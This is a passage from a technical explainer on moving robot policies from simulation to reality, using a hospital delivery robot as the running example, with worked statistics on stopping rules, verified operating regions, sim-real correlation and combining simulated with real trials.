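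Developers can instead use real data to build the simulated scene. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reconstruct a robot's workspace from a video, and a coding agent to write and test a control program in randomised versions of that scene. On real robots, the overall success rate was 80% of the simulated rate, so a program that succeeded 90% of the time in simulation would succeed about 72% of the time in reality if it matched this average. The 80% figure measures how well the programs transferred, but not how much the real video improved them.

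### What each method assumes, and how it fails

Each method relies on a different assumption about the real world, and the robot's logs can reveal when that assumption is wrong.

| Method | Assumption | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | The simulator contains the mechanisms that matter, and their values stay as measured | Prediction errors rise at a new speed or load, or as the robot ages |
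| Domain randomisation | Real conditions lie within the simulated range, and a good average is good enough | Failures cluster on one kind of floor or load, or the robot is slow everywhere |
| SPiDR | The simulated versions disagree wherever they are badly wrong | The robot incurs costs in states where v was low |
| Context-aware policy | Recent movement reveals the conditions, and they last long enough for the policy to adapt | Failures cluster at the start of a run or just after the conditions change |
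| Training on mixed data | The real recordings cover the situations that the robot will meet | The robot does well on the recorded routes and poorly on others |

After a collision, the engineers can check SPiDR's assumption by recreating the robot's last few states and actions in the randomised simulators and calculating v. A low value suggests that all the simulators share the same error, so the engineers should look for a missing mechanism before increasing λ.

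A large λ can also delay the discovery of a fault, because the robot drives slowly and a motor delay missing from the simulator may cause no trouble at that speed. The fault then appears only when the engineers reduce λ to speed up deliveries. Before reducing it, they should record the robot at the higher speed in an empty corridor and check that the simulator still predicts how it moves.

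## Deciding when to stop training in the simulator

Training in a simulator could go on indefinitely, so the supervisor needs a rule for ending it. One appealing but possibly unreliable rule is to stop when the learning curve, which plots simulated return against training time, goes flat.

A flat curve shows only that training has stopped improving the average return in the simulator. The learning algorithm may be stuck on a poor policy. The curve can also stay flat while the policy gets worse in the real world. Simulated return is the real return plus the simulator's overestimate, so if the real return falls by 3 points while the overestimate rises by 3, the curve doesn't change. Because the curve plots an average, it can also hide rare disasters.

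*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compares four versions of a common reinforcement learning algorithm on two tasks: keeping a pole upright on a cart that moves along a rail (the *cart-pole*), and flying a four-rotor drone to a point and hovering there. On each task, the four learning curves levelled off at similar returns. The researchers then started the policies from many new states and counted the runs that broke a limit on position, angle or speed. Depending on the policy, 2.6% to 13.7% of cart-pole runs and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone runs did so, and the supervisor could not have told the best drone policy from the worst by their learning curves.

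The usual tests are also too short to reveal such failures. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) reports that researchers typically average results over 5 to 10 random seeds. A policy that fails on 5% of runs has a 60% chance of getting through ten without a failure. In the paper's much longer test of 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, 19 did something unsafe, such as falling. A policy failed the test if it had even one unsafe run, so the result doesn't show how often these policies fell.

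Before any real run, a team can test how the policy performs in simulated worlds it hasn't trained in, from which starting states it stays safe there, and whether it still works in a different simulator. These tests can't establish whether the real hospital resembles any of those worlds.

### SPOTA: comparing the policy with rivals

Muratore and colleagues turned their analysis of simulation optimisation bias into a stopping rule called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment). If a policy has learned the quirks of the simulators it trained in, a rival trained in other simulators should clearly beat it there. SPOTA measures by how much:

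1. The program draws several sets of physical parameters from the distribution chosen for domain randomisation, and trains a candidate policy in those simulators. The first round uses five.
2. It draws new simulators and trains a reference policy in them, starting from a copy of the candidate. It does this 20 times. In the first round, each reference has one simulator.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators and calculates the candidate's loss, G = J(reference) − J(candidate).
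4. If G is negative, the reference did worse than the candidate despite training there. The program then looks for a better policy among the other references, and if none beats the candidate, it sets G to 0.
5. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average of G.
6. If the bound is at or below a threshold that the team chose beforehand, training ends. Otherwise the program trains a new candidate and new references in a larger number of simulators.

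In step 3, the program gives both policies the same random seeds, so they face the same starting states and sensor noise. Otherwise, one policy for a delivery robot might get less reward than the other only because its trips started further from the ward.

Step 5 uses the *bootstrap*, a way to estimate how much an average would vary if someone collected the data again. The program draws values at random from the list of losses, putting each one back, until it has a new list of the same length, and takes the average. It does this 1,000 times. The bound is

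U = 2 × (average loss) − q,

where q is the 5th percentile of the 1,000 averages. Suppose the delivery robot's average loss is 3.0 points and q is 1.6. Then U is 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4, so training would stop with a threshold of 5 but continue with a threshold of 4.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies, and with these settings only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into the policy the team will use, while the rest goes into the comparison.

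Muratore and colleagues first checked the estimate on a toy problem. A passenger in a catapult doesn't know whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus, and wants to set its spring to fly as low as possible. With 30 sampled worlds, the chosen setting threw the passenger 4.23 metres higher than the best setting would have. The estimated loss was 4.97 metres. The estimate was cautious in this way on average, but not in every one of the 100 repetitions.

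### What the hardware trials showed

The researchers then trained policies for two real machines, a cart-pole and a ball balancer, which tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre. For the ball balancer, they randomised parameters including the ball's mass, friction, gravity and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. They set the thresholds at 50 points for the ball balancer and 60 for the cart-pole, a few percent of the highest possible return. Training ended with bounds of 46.42 and 55.14, respectively.

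SPOTA was compared with two other training methods. EPOpt also trains in randomised simulators, but it concentrates on the hardest ones and has no such stopping rule. The other method was ordinary training in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values. Each policy was tested in 40 four-second runs on the ball balancer, from eight starting positions, and 10 eight-second runs on the cart-pole.

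The policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but 2 trials on the ball balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies succeeded in most cases without further training.

These trials are good evidence for randomisation but provide little evidence about the stopping rule, because EPOpt's policies mostly transferred without it. To test the rule, someone would have to stop training at several bounds and check whether the policies with lower bounds do better on the real machine.

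SPOTA's main limit is that its assurance covers only worlds drawn from the assumed distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the real world is among them. All the policies lost more performance on the real cart-pole than on the ball balancer. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear. In the corridor example, if every simulator leaves out the wheels' delay, the candidate and all 20 references will learn the same overly sharp correction. The loss will be close to zero, and SPOTA will end training even though the real robot will weave.

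The bound also measures loss relative to other policies. If the candidate collides on 5% of trips and no reference policy does better, the loss is zero, but the collision rate is still five times the hospital's limit. Poorly trained reference policies can also make the candidate look good. The researchers consider this dependence on the learning algorithm their method's most notable limitation. The paper describes the bound as a limit on the loss in another world from the same distribution, but the calculation limits the average loss over such worlds, so the loss in a particular one can be much larger.

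### Verified operating regions

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo published a method that produces a policy together with an *operating region*, a set of starting states from which the policy has passed a statistical safety test. They propose using the size of this region as a measure of readiness.

The region is an ellipsoid, the set of states s for which sᵀPs ≤ 1, where the matrix P sets its shape. For a delivery robot that is x centimetres from the middle of the corridor and drifting sideways at v centimetres per second, it might be

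(x/10)² + (v/20)² ≤ 1.

The robot can then start up to 10 cm off if it isn't drifting, or drift at up to 20 cm/s if it is in the middle. A robot that is 9 cm off and drifting at 15 cm/s is outside the region, because the sum (9/10)² + (15/20)² is about 1.4, which is above the limit of 1.

Training starts with a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe if an approximate model of the machine is correct. The program trains a neural network on a set of *scenarios*, each a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, runs them on the scenarios with the worst results, and moves the network's parameters toward those of the copies that did best.

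The verification step then draws new scenarios at random. If the policy breaks a safety limit or earns less than a set minimum return in any of them, the program adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from the beginning. If the test ends without a failure, the researchers can state with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. The simplest such test needs 459 runs, because a policy that fails 1% of the time would pass all of them with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. The test in *SMC-ES* is stricter and needs well over 1,000 runs.

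After a policy passes, the *curriculum* extends the region along one axis, and the program trains and tests again. If the program can't find a policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops extending that axis. The process ends when it can't extend any axis.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for the cart-pole, which has a four-dimensional state, and 224.04 times as large for the drone, which has a twelve-dimensional state. If these figures are volumes, which the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by an average factor of about 1.57 in each dimension. A supervisor therefore can't compare region sizes between different machines. For one machine, the limits on each variable are more useful to know than the total volume.

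Two versions of the policy passed the test throughout the enlarged regions. One had trained with random noise in its sensor readings and motor commands. The researchers tried both on a real cart-pole and a real drone, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. Both worked, and the version trained with noise usually did better. On the cart-pole without the fan, it settled in less than 2 seconds from each of three starting positions, while the other took between 14 and 19 seconds. The size of the region could not have predicted this difference, since both versions had passed in the same region.

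The evidence for judging readiness by the size of the verified region comes from comparing policies from the first and last stages of the curriculum. For the cart-pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to keep the pole up, and the one trained with noise succeeded but was less stable than its final version. For the drone, neither first-stage policy completed its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on more of their own failures, and either difference could explain the improvement.

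*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides a counterexample. It compared ordinary networks with *residual* policies, in which a network adds corrections to a fixed linear controller. It scored the drone policies from 0% for no enlargement to 100% for the largest region that the safety limits allow. At 50 actions per second, the residual policies averaged 94% and the ordinary ones 82%. At 100 actions per second, the averages were 87% and 86%. When the team flew the best verified policy of each type, the ordinary policy completed the course, but the residual policy crashed at both rates.

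The researchers blame the fixed controller, which depends on a model that didn't match the real drone well. The averages include networks of several sizes, so they don't give the region sizes for the two policies that flew. Still, anyone who chose the type of policy with the larger average regions would have picked the one that crashed. Region size may be reasonable for tracking one policy's progress, but it is a poor way to choose between policies of different designs.

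The 1% also refers to scenarios that the program draws evenly from the region, while a real robot starts from some states far more often than others. Suppose the delivery robot fails from 0.1% of the region. It would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. But if the states it fails from are beside the pharmacy door, where a third of its trips begin, it would fail on a third of its trips.

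### Checking the policy in a second simulator

A second simulator must be independent of the first, and *SimEX* (2026) gives a useful standard. It uses a second simulator in place of the real robot. The two simulators differ in their physics code, method of calculating contact forces, object models, rendering and parameters. The coding agent that writes the robot's program can't inspect the second simulator's state or source code. Two copies of the same physics engine with different friction values would not meet this standard.

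*Booster Lab* (2026), a system for training humanoid robots to walk, tests the finished policy in two simulators before it controls the robot. The team first runs the policy in MuJoCo, then in Webots with the robot model and software interface that the policy will use on the real machine. The second check can catch faults in the software around the policy as well as in the physics. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) similarly uses the same observation and control code in its simulator check and on the robot. One of its policies carried out a 43-second whole-body movement on a real humanoid.

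In Booster Lab, the team may respond to a failure in either simulator by changing the training and trying again. This is sensible, but each change makes the check less independent, because the team is adjusting the training until the policy passes. After several changes, the supervisor should ask for a final test under conditions that nobody has used to adjust the training.

The two simulators may give different rewards for the same behaviour, so comparing raw scores can be misleading. *UniLab* (2026) runs the same policy for 100 episodes in each simulator, using the reward weights from the policy's training, and reports how much each measure changes. If the delivery robot earns 80 points in the first simulator and 50 in the second under the same reward rules, the engineers should find out what the robot did differently before they train it further.

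The check is more informative if the second simulator is closer to the real robot. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a robot learns its movements in IsaacLab, which suits fast experiments. The team then trains a second policy to imitate those movements in a MuJoCo model it has checked against the hardware, and puts that policy on the robot. The hospital could similarly keep a slow, carefully measured simulator for the last stage.

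Failure in a second simulator is a good reason to reject a policy, but a pass is still only weak evidence that the policy will work in reality. Before the real flights, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo ran their policies and the linear controller in Gazebo with a model from the drone's manufacturer, and all of them did about equally well. On the real drone, the linear controller was slower than the learned policies, and it failed when the fan was on. In the follow-up, the residual policy did better than the ordinary one in Gazebo and then crashed in reality.

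### Entry conditions for the delivery robot

Before training starts, the supervisor should set the conditions for leaving the simulator. A team that has spent months on a policy that just misses a limit will find reasons to move the limit. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a dangerous policy will pass. If each test has a 1% chance of passing a policy that is too dangerous, a team that tests 20 such policies has an 18% chance of passing at least one.

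The conditions for the hospital might look like this, though the numbers are illustrative. A policy that meets them qualifies for the next round of tests but is not yet cleared to drive through the wards.

- **Range of worlds.** The engineers write down the ranges of floor friction, load and motor delay used in training, and the measurements behind them. They don't narrow a range because the policy does badly in part of it.
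- **Real data.** They list every use of real recordings. *Physical AI* warns that developers may call a transfer "zero-shot" although they used real data to fit the simulator or to choose among saved versions of the policy. Recordings used in this way can't also serve as an independent test.
- **Loss against rivals.** In simulators that the candidate hasn't trained in, the upper bound on its average loss to the reference policies is at most 5% of its return.
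- **Collisions.** The candidate completes 6,212 new simulated trips without a collision on each type of floor, including the most slippery. This shows with 99.8% confidence that it collides on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trips. The hospital's real limit is 1 in 100, so the condition leaves a tenfold margin for the simulator's errors. Since a policy that collides once in 10,000 trips would pass on a given floor only about 54% of the time, the engineers need to aim well below the limit.
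- **Operating region.** The verified region includes every speed, load and distance from the middle of the corridor that the job requires. The test also draws trips from the places where the robot will really start. If the robot finds itself outside the region, it stops and calls a porter.
- **Second simulator.** In a simulator with a different physics engine and the robot's own control software, the return falls by no more than 10% and the candidate still meets the collision limit.
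- **Impossible transitions.** The engineers have watched the runs with the highest returns and can explain how the robot earned them.
- **Choice of version.** If several saved versions pass, the earliest one goes forward, to limit overfitting to the simulator.
- **No changes afterwards.** The version that passed is the one that runs on the robot, and it doesn't continue learning. Even compressing the network to fit a smaller chip means repeating the tests, since Cao and colleagues point out that this invalidates a statistical guarantee.
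- **Number of attempts.** The team may submit five candidates. With a 0.2% chance of error in each collision test, the chance that a policy over the simulated collision limit gets through is at most 1% in total. If all five fail, the engineers go back to the simulator and the training method, and the conditions stay as they are.

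## Estimating real performance from simulated and real trials

When a policy meets the entry conditions, all its scores come from simulators, so the supervisor needs an estimate of how it will perform in the hospital. The engineers can base this estimate on simulated runs, a limited number of real trials, or both.

How much simulated runs help depends on what they are used to decide. Checking the 1% collision limit requires the simulator to give the right collision rate. Choosing between two candidates only requires it to rank them correctly. Deciding where in the building someone should watch the robot requires simulated failures to occur under the same conditions as real ones. A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at the others, so each needs its own measure.

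### Measuring rates, rankings and failures

Engineers can compare success rates by taking the difference between the simulated and real rates, and can average that difference over several policies. Each rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which the best of four policies succeeded on 53.9% of runs under conditions like those in its training, but on 34.3% with altered scenes, objects or instructions. The company also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, control the simulated robot, and it succeeded on 36.15% of the altered runs. But Astra took more than 30 seconds to plan each short series of movements, and the simulator paused while it did so, whereas people and objects in a real setting could keep moving.

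For rankings, researchers commonly use three measures. The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely simulated scores x and real scores y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Both correlations equal 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose three delivery policies succeed on 90%, 88% and 60% of real trips. A simulator that gives them 45%, 44% and 30% scores 1 on both measures, although every simulated rate is half the real one.

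The third measure, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), accounts for how much the misranked policies differ in real performance. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then averages these differences over all policies. If the simulator swaps the two best delivery policies, the MMRV is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or 1.3 percentage points, compared with (0 + 28 + 28)/3, or 18.7 points, if it swaps the second and third. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

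For failures, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares how much different changes to a task hurt a policy. The *sensitivity* to one kind of change is

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate),

where the best and worst are taken over all the kinds of change. If the delivery robot succeeds on 95% of trips under new lighting, 85% with rearranged furniture and 75% with unfamiliar loads, its sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. A simulator with realistic failures should give similar values.

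### Two comparisons from 2026

That study tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to handle. For each task and kind of change, they ran each policy 20 times in simulation and five times in reality, a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The ranking measures in the table are averages over the kinds of change.

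| | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV | Sensitivity: appearance | Layout | Instruction | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |
| Real robot | – | – | – | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

REALM ranked policies most accurately and had the most realistic failures. In REALM, as on the real robot, new objects did the most harm and changes in appearance the least. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most harm, so a team using it would have paid too little attention to new objects. The averages also hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the instructions changed (a Spearman correlation of 1), but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance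 changed (0).

The researchers conclude that simulators which rank policies well also make them fail in realistic ways, but they base this on only three simulators. They also replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber. This changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking.

A policy trained mostly on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulator looks unfamiliar. One remedy is to fine-tune each policy on a few demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. In REALM, this raised the average Spearman correlation with the real results from 0.700 to 0.875, halved the MMRV to 0.015, and cut the average error in sensitivity from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, the sensitivities matched reality less well than without fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute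 to overfitting. They chose ten using the same real runs they used to measure the improvement, so some of its advantage may be luck. Fine-tuning also offers little to the hospital, because its robot already learned in the simulator.

X Square Robot evaluated its simulator by comparing one policy's simulated and real results on eight tasks. The policy was trained without simulated data. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three precision tasks lowered it to 0.74. When the company scored partial progress instead of success, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.84. The 0.84 is the figure in the report's summary.

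Individual runs show what went wrong. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. When a simulated attempt failed, the legs of the glasses could fold, leaving the policy in a situation it had never encountered. On another task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the success rates were similar (100% in real runs and 80% in simulated ones), but the behaviour differed. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed several attempts in nearly every run, and ten in one example.

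These correlations show that simulated results mostly predict which tasks are hard for one policy, but they don't establish whether those results can be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. To choose between two candidate policies for the same delivery job, the hospital needs a correlation across policies.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

With only a few policies or tasks, a high correlation may be luck. There are 120 ways to order five policies, and 14 of them have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order. A simulator that ranked five policies at random would therefore do that well about 12% of the time.

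Fisher's formula gives a rough 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation. It converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(N − 3), where N is the number of policies or tasks, and converts the two results back to correlations.

| Result | r | N | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM, changed layout | 0.865 | 5 policies | −0.07 to 0.99 |
| X2Real, general tasks | 0.96 | 5 tasks | 0.51 to nearly 1 |
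| X2Real, all tasks | 0.74 | 8 tasks | 0.07 to 0.95 |
| RoboWorld | 0.989 | 8 policies | 0.94 to nearly 1 |

The last row comes from *RoboWorld*, which compared a learned simulator with a leaderboard of real robot trials. Eight policies are enough to support a strong claim when the agreement is that close. The two X2Real intervals overlap so much that the fall from 0.96 to 0.74 is weak evidence by itself. The folded glasses are better evidence of a problem with precision tasks. The formula treats the policies or tasks as a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, which they rarely are.

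A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of s and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of e, the expected correlation is about s/√(s² + e²). When e is 5 percentage points, the correlation is 0.97 if s is 20 points and 0.51 if s is 3. A simulator that correlates strongly with reality across a mixed set of policies can therefore be of little use for choosing between two good ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) included partly trained versions of its four policies, which probably widened the range of success rates. It found strong correlations despite a bias in the simulated scores, and concluded only that a policy that does *substantially* better in the simulator will probably do better in reality.

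Pooling results from several tasks gives more data points but brings back the problem with X2Real. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. Such a correlation can be high because the same tasks are hard in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task.

More simulated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) increased the number of simulated starting positions to 200, which narrowed the confidence intervals and stabilised the correlations. But extra simulated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few policies or few real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025), for example, bases its real ranking on 20 runs per policy in each environment. If a policy succeeds on 16 of 20 runs, the exact 95%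 interval for its true success rate is 56% to 94%, so the real ranking used to judge the simulator may be wrong.

More fundamentally, the hospital can't assume that a published correlation applies to its delivery robot, because these studies mostly tested policies trained on real data. The robot trained in a simulator and may have learned to rely on the simulator's flaws, as the sliding robots in the Habitat study did.

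### What real trials alone can show

Suppose the delivery robot makes n real trips without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 30 trips without a collision, the bound is 9.5%, so the true collision rate could still be more than nine times the hospital's limit. The bound first falls below 1% at 299 collision-free trips. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

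A robot that easily meets the limit may still collide once in 299 trips by chance. The hospital can allow for this by planning a longer test. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a robot whose true collision rate is 1% or higher.

| Collisions allowed | Trips needed | Days at 50 trips a day | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 6 | 22% | 74% |
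| 1 | 473 | 10 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 13 | 39% | 97% |

A robot that is twice as safe as the hospital requires will usually fail all three tests. To pass reliably without a very long test, it has to be about ten times as safe.

The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and represent the robot's normal work. If the engineers completed 299 trips in a dry, empty corridor at night, they would learn little about how the robot performs on a wet floor during visiting hours.

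Comparing two policies takes even more trials. The engineers would need about 900 trips with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 85% and 80%. Most robotics studies use only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

### Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

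Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial in a method called SureSim. The engineers draw a set of situations at random from those the robot will meet, and run some of them in both the simulator and reality. These are the *pairs*. They run the remaining situations only in the simulator. The estimate is then

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

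The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose the delivery robot completes 87% of 1,000 simulated trips. The engineers then run each of 50 further trips both in simulation and in reality, and the robot completes 43 in simulation and 40 in reality. The correction is −3/50, or −6 percentage points, so the estimate is 81%.

How precise that estimate is depends on how often the simulator and reality agree on the same trip. With n pairs and N further simulated runs, the standard error is

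√[Var(real − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N].

Suppose the true success rate is 80% in both, with 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs:

- The 50 real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 0.057.
- If the outcomes disagree in 4% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference is 0.04. The combined standard error is √(0.04/50 + 0.16/1,000), or 0.031.
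- If the outcomes are unrelated, the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the combined standard error is 0.081.

In the second case, the hospital would need about 167 real trials to reach the same precision without the simulator. In the third, the correction adds so much noise that the combined estimate is only as precise as one from 24 real trials. In this example, the simulator stops helping once it disagrees with reality in about 15% of pairs. Extra simulated runs also soon add little precision. In the second case, a million of them would reduce the standard error only from 0.031 to 0.028, while 50 more pairs would reduce it to 0.024.

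The relevant correlation is between simulated and real outcomes across individual runs of one policy. A simulator could rank eight policies almost perfectly and still predict no better than chance which of one policy's runs will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on two policies, using a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The second, a general-purpose model called π₀, had been given demonstrations for seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for success. Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, plus simulated trials with 700 to about 2,100 further objects. The researchers compared SureSim's 90% confidence intervals with those from real trials alone.

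| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. SureSim saves fewer trials than the variances alone might suggest (nearly half), probably because its intervals have to hold for small samples and for any pattern of scores between 0 and 1.

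Two real runs from the same starting position can end differently, so a single simulated run is a poor match for a single real one. To get these correlations, the researchers used the same random seeds in the simulated and real runs and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

The last row matters most to the hospital. The average real score for π₀ from the three easier positions was 0.983, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. A delivery robot that is nearly ready will also succeed on almost every trip, so the method may help least when the supervisor is close to approving the robot.

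The guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same population as the pairs, but here the extra objects came from a different collection. With four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been harder. If they were, the combined estimate would be about 5 points too low, and more simulated runs wouldn't correct the error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

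Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, protect the estimate against a useless simulator by multiplying its scores by a weight β:

average of (real − β × simulated) over the pairs + β × average simulated score.

With β = 1, this is the correction above, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. At the best β, the variance is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)] × Var(real),

where ρ is the correlation within pairs. This is never worse than using the real trials alone. In the example, the best weight gives a standard error of 0.029 when 4% of pairs disagree, and 0.057 when the outcomes are unrelated. The second set of scores doesn't have to come from a simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest that logs from an earlier policy can also serve, so the hospital might use records from its previous robot if they help to predict how the new one does on the same kind of trip.

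The engineers must estimate the best β and the remaining variance from the same few pairs, and they may get both wrong. Badithela and colleagues point out that the resulting interval therefore has no guarantee in small samples. In their tests, which used one simulator setting in place of the real world, the interval appeared to become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

### Rare and severe failures

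This problem is worst for collisions. Suppose the robot collides on 0.2% of 10,000 simulated trips, and 50 pairs of simulated and real trips contain no collisions. The correction and its measured variance are then both zero, so the ordinary formula gives an estimate of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. That precision is misleading, because 50 real trips without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. The 10,000 simulated trips don't lower that bound, because the pairs contain no evidence about how simulated collisions relate to real ones.

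For severe failures, even the real trials become impractical. If the hospital will accept at most one serious injury in 100,000 trips, it needs about 300,000 trips without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. At 50 trips a day, that would take more than 16 years. Luo and colleagues say that their statistical method is only one part of validation, and that rare extreme results and known types of failure need separate tests.

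One such test is to stage the dangerous situation. For the bed that rolls out of a lift once in 5,000 trips, the engineers can push an empty bed into the robot's path 299 times, varying the speed and angle. If the robot avoids it every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters, which would mean fewer than 1 such failure in 500,000 ordinary trips. The calculation depends on the estimate of 1 in 5,000 and on how realistic the staged encounters are, and it covers only the dangers that someone has thought of.

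Searching for failures in the simulator is most useful for choosing which situations to stage with the real robot. *ROBOGATE* (2026) criticises standard test suites for using fixed configurations, often only under normal conditions. It varies properties such as friction and mass and concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure. Engineers can't read a failure rate directly from such a search, because it deliberately favours difficult situations. If the robot collides on 40% of simulated trips with a heavy load on a wet floor, and one in 500 of the hospital's trips is like this, these trips add 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

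### Testing until the robot passes

These error rates all assume the team decides beforehand how many trials to run. Suppose the hospital requires 299 clean trips in a row and the engineers restart the count after each collision. A robot with a true collision rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it will eventually pass if the engineers keep going. On average, this would take about 1,900 trips, or 38 days. Someone who saw only the last 299 trips would think the robot had passed a demanding test.

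Extending the test after a collision causes a smaller version of the same problem. The three tests in the earlier table each have at most a 5% chance of passing a robot that collides on 1% of its trips. But if the engineers plan for 299 clean trips, continue to 473 after one collision, and continue to 628 after a second, that robot's chance of passing at some point rises to 9%.

Comparisons between policies have this problem too. If two policies are equally good and a team runs a conventional test with a 5% error rate after each of five equal batches of trials, the chance of finding a difference at some point is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes this use of fixed-size tests as p-hacking, which means analysing data until a result looks significant. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions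 enables anytime-valid inference*, likewise note that looking at the data early invalidates the usual error guarantees. Their method is one of several that remain valid at every sample size.

A simpler solution is to divide the permitted error among a fixed number of checks, as the hospital's entry conditions do for five candidates. When a team compares many policies, however, this requires more trials per comparison. *AnyRank* (2026) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so an overall limit of 5% would allow each comparison an error rate of only about 0.1%.

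The risk grows when software does the checking. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a program in which an AI agent repeatedly retrains and tests a robot policy without human supervision. The program accepts a new version outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error. Otherwise, it compares the two versions again on matched trials. If the old version succeeded on 30 of 50 runs, the new one would need at least 43 successes to be accepted outright. Yu adopted this threshold after an earlier version of the program accepted a gain of 8 points without confirmation. In Yu's tests, a stricter threshold reduced false acceptances from between 0.005 and 0.021 per run of the program to 0.001.

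Preventing false acceptances didn't help the program choose the best version. In the one series of policies that Yu examined, every method that selected a version by its measured score did 5.6 to 10 points worse on new tests than taking the last version. Yu tested only in simulation, so the result may not hold on a real robot, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest of several noisy scores can be worse than ignoring the scores.

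## Testing a new policy on recorded data before it acts

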